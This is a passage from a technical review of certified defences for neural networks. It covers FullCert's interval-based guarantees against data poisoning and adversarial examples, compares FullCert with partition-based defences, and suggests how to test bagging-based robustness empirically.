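*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gave the first deterministic certificates for neural networks that cover both data poisoning and adversarial examples. Like Abstract Gradient Training, it tracks a range for every weight during training. It then assigns a range to every pixel of the test image and checks that the label is correct for every combination of weights and pixel values within these ranges. For example, if a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a pixel between 0.4 and 0.6, their product lies between 0.36 and 0.66. The ranges widen with every layer and every training step.

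The attacker in FullCert may alter every training image, but each pixel only by an imperceptible amount. Partitioning defends against an attacker who can poison only a limited number of examples but can change each one by any amount, so neither certificate implies the other.

Joint guarantees are hard to obtain even for small changes. In the retinal scan experiment, certified accuracy fell below 50% even without poisoning once the attacker could change each pixel of the test image by 0.009. Poisoned training data reduced it further.

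The poisoning experiments do not test Montasser's theorem about bagged RERM, because they leave the test input unchanged. Levine and Feizi cite earlier proposals to use bagging as a practical defence, against poisoning in 2011 and against altered test inputs in 2016, both without certificates. To test the theorem's prediction on neural networks, one would train many networks adversarially on resamples of the data. The attacker would then search for inputs that fool the vote itself, since attacks designed for a single network could make the vote look safer than it is. The comparison should also include one adversarially trained network as large as all the voters together, because any improvement might otherwise come from the extra size and not from the vote.
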